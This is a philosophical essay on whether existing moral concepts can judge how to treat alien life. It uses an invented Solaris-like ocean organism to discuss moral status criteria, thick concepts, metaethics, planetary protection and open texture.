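# Judging Alien Life and Other Unfamiliar Cases When the Moral Concepts Are Missing

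## What does it mean for a moral case to need concepts we lack?

People use moral concepts, such as cruelty, consent and harm, to pick out what matters morally in a situation. They formed these concepts by dealing with one another and with animals, and most of the cases they meet resemble those earlier ones, but alien life might not. When people judge how to treat a being very unlike themselves, their existing concepts may work well enough, or may apply only with some strain. A correct judgement might also need a concept that nobody has yet. The problem belongs partly to ethics, the study of how to act, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

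### The ocean organism

In an invented case, explorers reach a planet covered entirely by one living ocean. The ocean is a continuous mass of gel, with no separate individuals and no offspring. Patterns of chemical activity form in it, last for some weeks and dissolve. When the explorers lower a probe, the gel around it reorganises over several hours, and the earlier pattern does not come back. Nothing the ocean does looks like pain or speech. If the explorers wall off a bay, the gel inside goes on living and forms its own patterns. If they take the wall down, the two masses merge without a seam. The explorers want to know whether they may go on probing, and whether they may build a barrier round the equator and study the two halves separately.

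This organism is modeled on the ocean in *Solaris*, a 1961 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, but the details above are invented. They leave out a large part of Lem's plot, in which scientists bombard the ocean with X-rays and it responds by producing living copies of people they remember. The copies look and talk like human beings, so the familiar moral concepts apply to them. Lem wrote that he chose an ocean to avoid personifying the alien, and the invented case keeps only that part of his idea.

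### Three ways to fall short

The explorers may simply lack facts, such as whether the ocean feels anything. That fact bears on the ocean's moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. A painting may deserve protection too, but for the sake of the people who value it. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, separates the moral question of which features give a being moral status from the empirical question of which beings have those features. If the explorers agree that the capacity to suffer is enough, only the empirical question remains. It may be very hard to answer about a body without nerves, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the explorers understand what they are asking.

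They may also have a concept and not know whether it applies. Suppose they know everything about the barrier's physical effects, including that both halves of the ocean live on but the planet-wide patterns are gone for good. They may still not know whether breaking up the ocean counts as killing. The concept of killing developed around organisms that die as units, and its past use may not settle this case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture.

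Granting the ocean moral status does not remove the difficulty. Many philosophers recognise a highest degree, full moral status, which carries a very strong presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly causing it to suffer. Explorers who granted the ocean full moral status would still not know whether the barrier destroys it. Some accounts add a strong reason to treat beings of full status fairly in relation to each other, but the explorers could not say how many beings they have to be fair to. There was one ocean before the barrier, perhaps two while it stood, and one again afterwards. The same difficulty arises for the analysis in *Moral Status*, on which a being has moral status only if it has interests, meaning that matters can go well or badly for "that individual". It is unclear what the individual would be.

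The remaining shortfall is a missing concept, one that the people judging lack and would need for a correct or adequate judgement of the case. Suppose that each probe does something to the ocean that matters morally. The ocean feels no pain, no part of it dies, it has no plans to frustrate, and it functions as well afterwards as before. Yet someone who fully understood the ocean would say that the explorers should have left it alone, and could explain why. The explorers could not follow the explanation, because it depends on a feature that they have no means of singling out.

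We can't give an example of a moral concept we still lack, because a reader who fully understood the description would then have the concept. The best evidence that moral concepts can be missing comes from the past, when people endured sexual harassment before anyone had that concept. For the ocean, the closest we have to an example is a proposal that stretches our existing vocabulary. Delon argues in *Agential value* that there could be beings without sentience whose lives are "sites of valence", roughly, lives in which things can be good or bad, and that such beings would have some moral status. He does not offer this as a complete argument, and he grants that the crux is whether valence requires sentience. If he is right that it doesn't, explorers who tested the ocean only for feeling would have run the wrong test. But his phrase uses existing words, and one could fairly ask whether it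 introduces a new concept or widens the existing concept of interests, since the border between an unsettled concept and a missing one is not sharp.

It still matters in practice whether the explorers lack facts or concepts, because more observation reliably fixes only a lack of facts. Two explorers who agree about where every molecule went can disagree about whether the barrier killed anything, and no further measurement will show that one of them was wrong about the ocean. A missing concept also affects the observations themselves, since observers record what they see under the headings they already have. In Lem's novel, for example, the science of the planet has shrunk after decades of work to observing, recording and classifying, and has produced an elaborate nomenclature for phenomena whose meaning escapes everyone. Balcerzan (1975), in *Seeking Only Man*, reads the whole book as a failed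 search for a language. He points to the many names for the visitors alone (polytheria, succubi, phantoms, Phi-creatures) and to the narrator's admission that all of them proved inadequate. *Revisiting Solaris* contains the stronger thesis that, in the novel, even the ocean's unknowability cannot be conceptualised.

A novel cannot establish the limits of inquiry, and observation can still help here, since an odd result may prompt someone to look for a new concept. But explorers who mistake a missing concept for a missing fact will respond by lowering another probe, and the probing itself may be morally wrong.

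### Why "good" and "wrong" are not enough

An explorer might reply that no concept is missing. People already have the concept "wrong", which can apply to any act, including acts towards oceans. If probing is wrong, then the sentence "probing is wrong" is true, and the explorers already have the words to say it.

The reply is correct but incomplete. "Wrong", like "good", "bad" and "ought", is a thin concept, meaning a general evaluative concept with little or no descriptive content. A thick concept both evaluates and describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of selfishness. To call an act selfish is to evaluate it as bad in some way, but the act is selfish only if the person also gave herself some priority over others. (The concept is what the word expresses, so people may have a concept for which their language has no single word.) The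 British philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, described such concepts as "action-guiding", because they usually indicate a reason to do or avoid something, and "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on how things are.

Thin concepts such as "wrong" express a verdict but leave open which features support it. If a new crew member is told not to be cruel to the ocean, she knows roughly what to look for: suffering, and people who inflict it gladly or don't care. If she is told only to do nothing wrong to it, she learns that some acts may be off limits, but not which ones. In everyday talk, the noun often helps identify the relevant features. A good knife has to be good as a knife, and everyone knows what knives are for. "A good condition for the ocean" is harder to interpret because nobody knows what it would be for an ocean of this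 kind to do well.

A general moral theory may not fill the gap. A utilitarian would tell the crew to count the ocean's welfare with everyone else's and choose the act with the best total. This gives them a procedure, but they also need to know what to count, and the usual candidates are pleasure and pain, with their intensity and duration. If what matters in the ocean is neither, the answer will leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a similar worry about ordinary ethics, where consequentialist, deontological and contractualist writers have concentrated on good and bad, right and wrong, and may have formed a simplistic or distorted picture of moral thought.

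Thick concepts also help explain why observation alone may not supply the missing concepts. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued against the view that a thick concept is a plain description with an attitude attached. If it were, he reasoned, someone who did not understand the attitude could learn the description and then apply the concept correctly to new cases. But an outsider who cannot see the point of calling anything chaste could not predict what the insiders will call chaste next. He concluded that no plain description covers exactly the same things as the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Williams accepted the argument and added that an anthropologist need not share the insiders' outlook but must at least grasp its point in imagination.

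A wiser visitor to the planet might have a word for what matters in the ocean and tell the crew, for each probe, whether the word applies. If McDowell is right, the crew could have a perfect record of her verdicts and a complete physics of the gel, and still be unable to apply the word to a new case without her.

Philosophers dispute whether a thick concept can be broken down into a description and a simpler evaluation. On reductive views, such as R. M. Hare's, it can, and an outsider with a good enough description could master its use. The crew in the ocean case could then acquire the missing concept more easily, since they already have "wrong" and would need only the right description. But lacking the concept would still differ from lacking a fact, because the crew would have to pick out that description from the endless number that are true of the ocean, and have some reason to attach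 "wrong" to it and not to the others.

Not every thick concept is worth having. Societies differ in which ones they have, and many people think "chaste" and "lewd" carry a mistaken sexual morality. On their view, a society without those concepts has lost nothing. Saying that the explorers are missing a concept therefore means that they need it to make the judgement, not just that someone else might have it. Why they need it depends on what moral judgements are.

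### What would be missing, on three views of morality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes more robust versions, which add that the facts are objective. For a robust realist, the missing concept would pick out a feature of the ocean, or of what the probes do to it, that exists and has moral weight whether or not anyone notices. On this view, the explorers are ignorant of that feature much as people were once ignorant of what water is.

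Realists disagree about how far science could help. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, whatever natural property a thing has, one can always sensibly ask whether the thing is good, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property. On his view, a complete science of the ocean would leave the moral question open. Naturalist realists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. They can allow that inquiry might identify what matters in the ocean with some natural property, though someone would first have to think of that property as a candidate. Realists also disagree about whether moral facts are the same for every species. Mulgan points out in *The ethics of ET* that if moral facts derive from human nature, as some naturalists hold, then species with other natures may have quite different moral facts, whereas non-naturalists expect any sufficiently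 sophisticated agent to perceive the same ones. So a naturalist of that kind could say that alien judges need a concept that humans do not need.

Constructivists deny that moral truths exist independently of reasoning about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that normative truths are not fixed by facts "independent of what rational agents would agree to" under specified conditions. Another version, which Schwartz and Velasco (2019) adopt from the philosopher Sharon Street, holds that a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view. If constructivists are right, the explorers lack a concept they need to carry out this reasoning properly. Kantian constructivists, for instance, ask whether the principle behind an act could serve as a law for all rational agents. An explorer who tests the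 principle "I will take samples when doing so advances knowledge" may find nothing wrong with it. A principle that mentioned what sampling does to the ocean might fail the test, but she lacks the concept she would need to formulate it.

Expressivists hold that moral language fundamentally expresses attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describing anything. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) summarizes the view as two claims: moral thought is non-representational, and the meaning of a moral sentence depends on its role in expressing such thought. On this view, the explorers lack a settled attitude that some things about the ocean would trigger and others would not, along with a word for sharing that attitude and arguing about it. They need not have overlooked any moral feature of the ocean. For an expressivist, judging whether they would be better off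 with the attitude and the word also means taking up an attitude. Expressivism differs less from realism than it may seem to, since many present-day expressivists accept that moral thoughts can be true or false.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think none of them are true. On this view, a new concept might be useful, but it could not make a moral judgement of the ocean correct.

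In the cases so far, we lacked thick concepts while the thin ones stayed fixed. Eklund doubts that the thin ones must stay fixed. He imagines a community with a different "ought", which he writes "ought*". It guides their choices exactly as "ought" guides ours, but it picks out different acts. Both communities may be equally accurate by their own standards, and each may find the other's conduct abhorrent. He also imagines a community whose normative concepts have no straightforward counterparts in ours. Eklund argues that we can't use "should" to ask which system to use, because "should" belongs to one of the systems, and that any question put in such terms is not the one we meant to ask. He thinks there may just be several systems, with no further question to answer.

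This is a problem for the idea of a missing concept, because "correct or adequate" is itself an evaluation, and the explorers have to make it with the concepts they have now. If the missing concept is thick, then once they acquire it they can ask, in their old thin vocabulary, whether acts that fall under it are wrong. But if the planet required a different "ought", there might be no shared term in which they could say they had been missing anything.

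## What do existing moral concepts say about alien life?

Persson (2012), in *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, found no academic work on the ethics of alien life from before 1972. Space ethicists since then have mostly used criteria that other philosophers developed for life on Earth. Persson applies four of them: being human (or having the reason or language that supposedly sets humans apart), being sentient, being alive, and being a species or ecosystem. His results range from strong protection for all alien life and every alien environment, inhabited or not, to no moral status for alien life.

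### What there is to judge so far

As of late 2026, nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth. The best candidate from Mars comes from a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in July 2024, in an ancient river valley at Jezero crater. In September 2025 Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that the rock holds organic carbon and small spots containing what appear to be the iron minerals vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes often produce these minerals when they get energy from organic matter in mud. Chemistry without life can produce them too, so the team called the find a "potential biosignature", a feature that may have a biological origin but needs more study. The decisive tests probably require laboratories on Earth, but the sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing programme for bringing samples back.

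The evidence from further away is weaker. In April 2025 a Cambridge team reported possible signs in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from marine microbes. Other teams reanalyzed the data and found no strong evidence for the gas.

The first real case is therefore more likely to involve microbes than anything like the ocean organism. The microbes may be extinct, because the rock at Jezero is billions of years old and any that marked it may have left no descendants.

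### Sentience

Persson thinks sentience, the capacity to experience things as good or bad, is the most defensible criterion for moral status. He argues that ethics deals with acts that affect others in ways that matter to them, and that things can matter only to a sentient being. On this view, all and only sentient beings count morally, wherever they come from and whatever their bodies are made of. A sentient robot or cloud would count even if no biologist would class it as alive.

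The philosopher Peter Singer takes the same view in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), holding that equal amounts of suffering are equally bad, whatever the sufferer's species or planet. He asks his students whether scientists could have killed and dissected E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, for the sake of very interesting research. They all say no, which commits them to moral concern for at least one nonhuman being. E.T. is a better test than a pig because people are used to eating pigs.

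The obvious difficulty is telling whether an alien suffers. Singer concludes that other animals suffer on the evidence that their nervous systems are like ours and that they behave as we do when we are in pain. Common ancestry strengthens the inference, since mechanisms we share with other animals plausibly work in similar ways. An alien would probably share no ancestor with us and might have no nerves. Singer replies that we can still learn a good deal from behaviour. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, yet octopuses solve new problems and learn by watching each other. If there are still reasonable grounds for suspecting that a being is sentient, he would give it the benefit of the doubt, with a discount for uncertainty.

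This reply works best for aliens that behave somewhat like animals. The ocean reorganises itself around a probe, but it is hard to say what that is evidence of. *Near and Dear?*, an article on animals only distantly related to humans, recommends leaving out animals that lack the brain and nervous system which, on current knowledge, emotional states require. That rule may be sensible for sponges, but it would exclude the ocean just because it lacks what feeling requires on Earth. Persson adds that even if we knew an alien was sentient, we would still have to learn what is good or bad from its point of view, and that this gets harder the less it resembles us.

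Other critics think the criterion excludes too much. Persson's argument needs the premise that things can matter only to a being with experiences, and Delon's suggestion about valence without sentience casts doubt on that premise. Persson can't settle the dispute by defining ethics as concern for what matters to others, because the dispute is over which beings have anything that matters to them.

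He does answer the worry that sentientism would leave Martian microbes unprotected. Someone who inherits an antique vase may value it as an end, not merely for its uses, though she owes nothing to the vase. Alien microbes could have the same "end value" for people, who might prize them for being so different from life on Earth. This is a good reason not to wipe them out. It is less helpful for the ocean, because explorers who value the ocean as a marvel have reason to keep it in existence but may also see that as a reason to keep sending probes to study it.

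### Being alive

Biocentrists hold that every living thing has moral status. In *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms* (2005), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell calls a view of this kind "teloempathy", a word he coined from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. On this view, an organism has interests if it shows even rudimentary conation, or striving, as a bacterium arguably does when it swims towards food. An organism with interests has a good of its own and deserves moral consideration. This doesn't depend on the organism's ancestry, so a Martian microbe would deserve the same treatment as an earthly one.

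An ethic that protects microbes is hard to follow, because people kill microbes every time they wash their hands. Cockell accepts that for individual microbes the ethic "can only be theoretical", and says that the working version applies to them collectively. Persson objects that an ethical principle has to be one that people can follow. Cockell later defended a scale of moral status, on which we may kill microbes for very important human interests but not when a reasonable effort would avoid it. This makes the view practicable, but it needs a reason for ranking people above microbes. Being alive doesn't supply one, since a person is not more alive than a bacterium. If the reason is that people are sentient, then the ranking depends on sentience rather than on being alive.

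Persson also denies that striving implies having interests. A plant grows towards the light, but he sees no reason to think that reaching it matters to the plant. A biocentrist could reply that a plant can fail to reach the light and die, whereas a river that dries up before the sea has not failed at anything. That does seem to distinguish living things from rivers, but whether the difference matters morally is the same question about valence as before.

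Cockell coined the term "teloempathy" with alien life in view, which is unusual for a moral term. But he explains it through the familiar concepts of interests, striving and a good of one's own, and his contribution is to extend them to smaller and stranger organisms. Someone who already had those concepts could reject the extension without lacking a concept.

The concept of life may be even less clear. In *Originism*, Cockell argues that a different biochemistry alone is not a reason to treat an organism differently. He thinks an ethical difference is most likely to arise because we cannot find a coherent definition of life, which biocentrists need to apply their criterion. NASA's working definition, for instance, is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Most people who watched the ocean for a week would probably call it alive, but it might not meet this definition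 because it has no offspring.

The theologian Ted Peters reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, Peters (2018) argues that several forms of responsibility ethics, which start from our responsibility for other life, commit the naturalistic fallacy by trying to derive what is good from what nature is like. (Moore's argument about goodness is the classic source of this charge.) Peters holds that the good defines itself and that nobody can derive it from nature. He bases a universal norm on the claim that life, and only life, can experience and appreciate the good, and concludes that living creatures have intrinsic value on Earth and anywhere else.

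One might object that Peters also appeals to a fact about nature. He can answer that this fact only identifies who can receive the good and doesn't define the good. A more serious problem is that even if only living things can experience the good, it doesn't follow that all of them can. Bacteria probably can't, so if experience is what counts, the argument seems to support sentientism. Peters might reply that the value belongs to life as a whole, because it gives rise to all the beings that experience the good. Cockell has made a related argument for microbes, that they can evolve into complex life. But this reply values present microbes for what their descendants might become, and the ocean won't have any descendants.

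### Reason, society and culture

People who reserve moral status for humans usually point to a trait such as rationality or language. Persson notes that some aliens might have that trait. Anyone who holds this view would then have to grant those aliens moral status or look for a new trait that excludes them, which would be transparently ad hoc. Aliens might also be so much more rational than we are that, by comparison, humans would rank near the animals the criterion was supposed to exclude.

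The philosopher Kelly Smith accepts that aliens could have value in themselves. In 2014 he began from "ratiocentrism", the view that reason separates beings with such value from things that are valuable only for their uses. He argued that sociality and culture tend to evolve together with reason, so the proper criterion is the triad of all three. If the link between them is strong enough, any beings capable of reflecting on moral value would have the triad themselves, and Smith expects them to value it too. He thinks this gives the criterion "a curious kind of objectivity". He also suggests a deeper foundation for the criterion, which is that species with the triad may be the best means of realising a tendency towards complexity in all life.

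Singer's objection to cognitive thresholds applies here. Infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities may lack one or more of these traits, and surely their interests count. A defender of the triad could reply that a being's status depends on whether its species typically has all three traits, but it is hard to see why one creature's status should depend on what other members of its species can do.

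The evidence for the package also comes from a single planet. On Earth, minds that reason about morality seem to have developed in groups, but the ocean has always been alone. Smith could answer that the ocean is very unlikely to reason, because reason does not evolve in solitude, and he may be right about evolved animals. But if the ocean did reason, it would be strange to refuse it moral status because it had been alone. If we would grant it status anyway, reason is the real criterion, and the other two traits are only signs of it. The expected agreement among alien thinkers is also weaker support than it looks, because it counts only the opinions of beings that the criterion favours.

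Smith opposes what he calls "Mariomania", the view that even Martian microbes would have the highest moral standing and that finding them should keep us off Mars. He thinks that moral standing doesn't come in degrees and that nothing can outweigh it, so granting it to microbes would make it impossible to choose between them and people. Someone who accepts degrees of moral standing can avoid that result, but then faces Cockell's problem of explaining those degrees.

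### Ecosystems, origins and the cosmos

Ecocentrists extend moral status to species and ecosystems, arguing that these too maintain and define themselves and pursue goals. On an inhabited planet, this view would forbid drastic changes to the environment but might allow visitors to kill some individuals. Some versions also forbid changing uninhabited worlds. Persson mainly objects that it is hard to see how anything could matter to an ecosystem. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan called the view "environmental fascism" because it can justify sacrificing a sentient individual for the good of a species. Ecocentrists reply that individuals count too, but part of an individual's status still depends on its role in the whole.

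One ecocentric theory, the land ethic, rests on ecological kinship and community. All life on Earth is related and interdependent, so moral concern can extend from the person to the whole system. Alien life with a separate origin is neither kin nor a member of the community, so it has no moral status under this theory.

The NASA scientist Christopher McKay draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* traces the question to an essay he published in 1990. McKay asks whether Martian life would be a "second genesis", meaning life that began independently of ours, or whether meteorites carried life between the two planets. If it is a second genesis, he thinks it has a right to continue existing even where its extinction would benefit life from Earth, and that people should help it flourish, if necessary by altering Mars. Until we know, he wants exploration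 to be biologically reversible, meaning that we could remove any Earth organisms we had brought. Microbes related to life on Earth would deserve some care too, since they might carry a genome found nowhere else.

A critic could ask why a separate origin should matter, since a microbe is no worse off for having ancestors unrelated to life on Earth. McKay's reply is that the richness and diversity of life in the universe has value, and two independent kinds of life are richer and more diverse than one. This explains why he would rather help the microbes spread than leave them alone. It also makes his view largely about what kind of universe is best, with the microbes benefiting because they contribute to it.

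Cosmocentric views are broader still. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, proposes in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* that, at a minimum, we should consider our place in a biological universe when we make ethical judgements. This is a reason not to favour our own kind, but it doesn't settle whose interests should prevail in a conflict, though it may be unfair to expect that of a minimum. The philosopher Anna Frammartino Wilks offers a more definite version. She starts from Kant's idea that organisms organise themselves and treats moral self-legislation, the capacity to give oneself a moral law, as a heightened form of the same capacity. Every living thing therefore has some value, and better self-legislators have more, so humans would be subordinate to aliens who were better at it than we are. The weak point is the step from self-organisation to self-legislation.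 She could reply that complex capacities often develop from simple ones, but the simple capacity need not have any of the moral importance of the complex one.

### Whom planetary protection protects

Space agencies already sterilise spacecraft to avoid carrying microbes to places such as Mars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the detailed guidelines. Its policy gives two reasons for them, protecting the scientific study of possible alien life and protecting Earth from whatever returning spacecraft might bring, and neither concerns the good of the aliens themselves.

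Dick thinks the rules nonetheless amount to a kind of biocentric ethic, and an inconsistent one, because they seem to grant alien microbes rights that we deny to microbes on Earth. Persson's distinction between status and value removes the inconsistency. We can kill the bacteria on a spacecraft because we value unspoiled Martian life more highly, without supposing that a Martian microbe has a higher status than one from Earth.

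For now, a rule that protects science and a rule that protects Martian life would require much the same conduct. After a discovery, they would require different conduct. Once biologists had all the samples they wanted, they would have less scientific reason to protect the remaining microbes, but any duty to the microbes would be as strong as before. Dick wrote in 2018 that no guidance existed for that situation. Twenty-six experts at a 2010 COSPAR workshop in Princeton had called for further investigation before any interference likely to harm alien life.

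In *Planetary protection*, Cockell (2005) proposes rebuilding the contamination rules on ethical grounds. He argues that human explorers will inevitably contaminate Mars, and that local contamination may be acceptable unless it would destroy a microbial ecosystem. He prefers the word "preservation" to "protection", and he describes a contamination event that his ethic might permit but the guidelines of the time would not. An ethic that gives every microbe intrinsic value could therefore sometimes be more permissive than rules that scientists made for their own purposes.

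### The ocean under each criterion

Applied to the ocean organism, the criteria give these results.

| Criterion | Does the ocean count? | What the criterion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Persson, Singer) | Only if it has experiences | What is good or bad for it, and how many subjects it contains |
| Striving (Cockell) | Yes, if its reorganising is a kind of striving | What it strives for, and whether a probe thwarts it |
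| Life's capacity for the good (Peters) | Yes, if it is alive | What good it could experience |
| Sociality, reason and culture (Smith) | No, as far as anyone can tell | What to do about a solitary reasoner |
| Ecosystem value | Yes on most versions, no on the land ethic | Whether losing the planet-wide patterns damages the system |
| Separate origin (McKay) | Yes, if it arose independently | Whether two thriving halves are a loss |
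| Cosmocentrism (Dick) | Probably | Nearly everything about how to treat it |

Most of these criteria could include the ocean, but none of them settles whether the explorers may build the barrier. For cases where ideas of welfare no longer help, *Near and Dear?* recommends another concept, animal integrity, which is roughly wholeness, and suggests that it might extend to whole habitats. It is unclear whether the barrier would violate the ocean's integrity or only rearrange the ocean. The barrier would cut a living thing in two, but the halves merge again without a seam, and the ocean may lose nothing that it can't recover by rejoining.

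### One subject or a billion

If we settle on sentience as the criterion, beings with a point of view count, but we still need a way to count points of view. This matters if the ocean somehow meets the criterion, because many who accept it would add up welfare across all the subjects affected. Suppose that a programme of probing gives each of 100 crew members 5 units of welfare and takes 1 unit from each subject in the ocean. If the ocean is a single subject, the gain is 500 and the loss is 1, so the crew should go ahead. If each of a billion chemical patterns is a subject, the loss is a billion, and the programme is a catastrophe.

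The number of subjects also affects what the explorers are doing. A probe that breaks up a pattern kills someone if the pattern was a subject, but it may only have changed the ocean's mood if the whole ocean is the subject. Suppose there is one subject before the barrier goes up and two afterwards, each faring as well as the undivided ocean did. Then, more oddly, putting up the barrier doubles the planet's welfare and taking it down halves it.

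Sentientism does not guarantee that total welfare stays the same however we divide the ocean into subjects. The total would stay the same if each subject's welfare fell in exact proportion as the number of subjects rose. But on Singer's view, suffering matters according to its intensity and duration, and a small subject might suffer as intensely as a large one.

A better answer is that there are as many subjects as there are unified streams of experience. The number would then be a fact about the ocean, though perhaps one that nobody could discover. This answer may well be right for people, whose experiences come in fairly clear bundles. But the ocean's patterns run into one another, and if they share some experiences but not others, there may be no definite number of streams. Using averages instead of totals doesn't avoid the problem, because calculating an average requires dividing by the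 number of subjects.

Large numbers of individuals can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept, even when nobody disputes the count. Sebo has written of a "rebugnant conclusion", on which a large enough number of insects could matter more than humanity does. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in a review essay that, if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", given recent developments in animal science and computer engineering. They note that one might find this absurd enough to reject the principles. In the ocean's case, the same principles would put the crew's interests far behind the ocean's or well ahead of them, depending on how many individuals the ocean counts as, which the principles don't specify.

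### Familiar disputes, or a missing concept?

Most of the disagreement about alien life comes from older disputes about life on Earth. Persson and Cockell disagree about the bacteria in a kitchen sink, and more facts about those bacteria probably wouldn't settle it. Ecocentrists and defenders of animal rights were arguing about wildlife before they argued about Mars. The range of views, from protecting everything alien to protecting nothing, is therefore poor evidence by itself that a concept is missing. Agreement would also be poor evidence that no concept is missing, because the problem of the barrier would remain even if everyone granted the ocean moral status.

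The better evidence is that a single criterion can fail to settle a case even when the physical facts are known, as happens with the barrier and with the number of subjects. But similar problems arise on Earth. A grove of aspens can be one organism with tens of thousands of trunks. Microbes swap genes across lineages so freely that biologists have trouble saying what a microbial species is, or when one has gone extinct. A sceptic could conclude that "individual" has always had unclear boundaries and that the ocean is one of the unclear cases, in which case people might only need to decide how to extend the word.

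To show that a moral concept is missing, one would have to argue that every such decision gets the ocean wrong. Perhaps it is a mistake to ask how many individuals the ocean contains, and an adequate judgement would need a way to say how well things are going there without first dividing the ocean into individuals for whom they go well or badly. None of the criteria in the table provides a way to do this.

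## Do existing concepts settle unprecedented cases?

The sceptic who says that people only need to decide how to extend a word such as "individual" assumes that a concept covers only the cases that people's use of it has settled. Beyond those cases, on this view, there is nothing to get right or wrong. If so, explorers who wonder whether the barrier kills the ocean have no answer to find and can only choose what to say.

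### The gigantic cat

Waismann introduced open texture in a 1945 paper about verification, which means establishing whether a statement is true. He imagined checking that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr. Then he supposed that the creature grew to a gigantic size, or that it could come back to life, and asked whether it would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He thought that people had limited the concept of a cat in the directions they needed and had never considered this direction.

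In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Someone could know everything about the giant creature's body and still not know whether to call it a cat.

This differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague because people hesitate over men of middling height, but we know where the doubt lies and can remove it by agreeing, for instance, to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" may cause no doubt in practice, yet Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation. We can't write rules in advance for such surprises because we don't know which ones to expect.

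Waismann also called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami criticises this description. He traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had access to, and argues that Wittgenstein's version is more precise. He also objects that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points (roughly, what a word applies to) from epistemic ones (roughly, what we can know). The cat passage does seem to mix the two, since Waismann asks whether he can be certain that there is a cat next door and then immediately turns to what he should call the creature. The explorers need to separate them, because whether the ocean feels anything is a different kind of question from whether the barrier kills it.

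Shapiro and Roberts also explain why only some cases raise this problem. Often a word's normal use depends on an assumption that doesn't hold in the new case. In an example they borrow from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, people once assumed, leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, that the same woman produced the egg, carried the foetus and raised the child. When technology allowed these to be three different women, it became fruitless to ask which was the "real" mother. We normally use "killing" on the assumption that a living body either goes on as one thing or dies, but the ocean does neither when the barrier goes up.

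### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the idea of open texture to explain how rules work. In a 1958 article, and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with cars but lack others, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. Hart described a core of settled meaning with a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Ogleznev (2022) points out in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that roller skates are hardly the extreme, barely imaginable cases Waismann had in mind. But ordinary cases were enough for Hart to show that a rule may not settle whether it applies.

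A judge still has to decide whether the roller skates count as vehicles. Hart criticised judges who treat some features of the standard vehicle, such as normally travelling on land, as necessary in every context, whatever the social consequences. An explorer could make the same mistake with the ocean. She might notice that when animals on Earth die, their bodies stop living, and conclude that the barrier can't kill the ocean because both halves live on. Her test fits the cases she knows, but those cases don't require her to apply it to the ocean.

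Shapiro and Roberts think new cases are easy to resolve. Speakers can decide whether an existing word applies, let the word take on more than one use, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The crew could likewise say that the barrier "divides" the ocean without killing it.

That would make the crew's reports clearer, but they would still have to decide whether they may divide it. Likewise, a court that uses the term "gestational mother" still has to decide who should raise the child. Convenience may be a good enough reason to draw the line around "cat" or "planet" in one place rather than another. But if the crew count the barrier as killing, they apply to it everything they believe about killing, so they need a moral reason to count it that way. And if some reasons can be better than others, the answer doesn't depend only on how the word has been used in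 the past.

### From past use to no fact

The sceptical argument is easier to assess in steps. It starts from a condition that Imocrante and Zanetti, in *Why Open Texture?*, use to explain what it takes for something to be definitely of a certain kind, namely that speakers' thoughts and practices must determine when the word applies. Put in terms of the barrier, the argument goes:

1. "Killing" applies to an act only if people's use of the word has set a condition for applying it, and the act meets that condition.
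2. People have used the word only for organisms that die as units, and never for anything like the ocean.
3. So their use has set no condition that the barrier either meets or fails.
4. So there is no fact about whether the barrier kills the ocean.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. A concept can cover cases that nobody has judged. A kitten born tomorrow will be a cat, although nobody has yet applied the word to it, and two enormous numbers that nobody has ever added still have a correct sum. Waismann accepted the point about numbers and contrasted the open texture of most everyday concepts with the closed texture of mathematical ones. Shapiro and Roberts also say that open texture should not lead to a general scepticism about meaning. A word can be perfectly clear in the situations where people use it, even if its meaning doesn't settle every conceivable case.

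So the sceptic has to show that the ocean differs from earlier cases in a way that matters to the concept. She can point to the failed assumption that bodies die as units, but even this is open to question, because there are partial precedents on Earth. Most people would not say that a biologist kills a flatworm by cutting it in two if each half grows into a whole worm, or that a gardener kills a perennial by dividing it. If these precedents carry over, past use of the concept implies that the barrier does not kill the ocean. But dividing the ocean permanently destroys its planet-wide patterns, and nobody thinks that dividing a perennial destroys anything like that.

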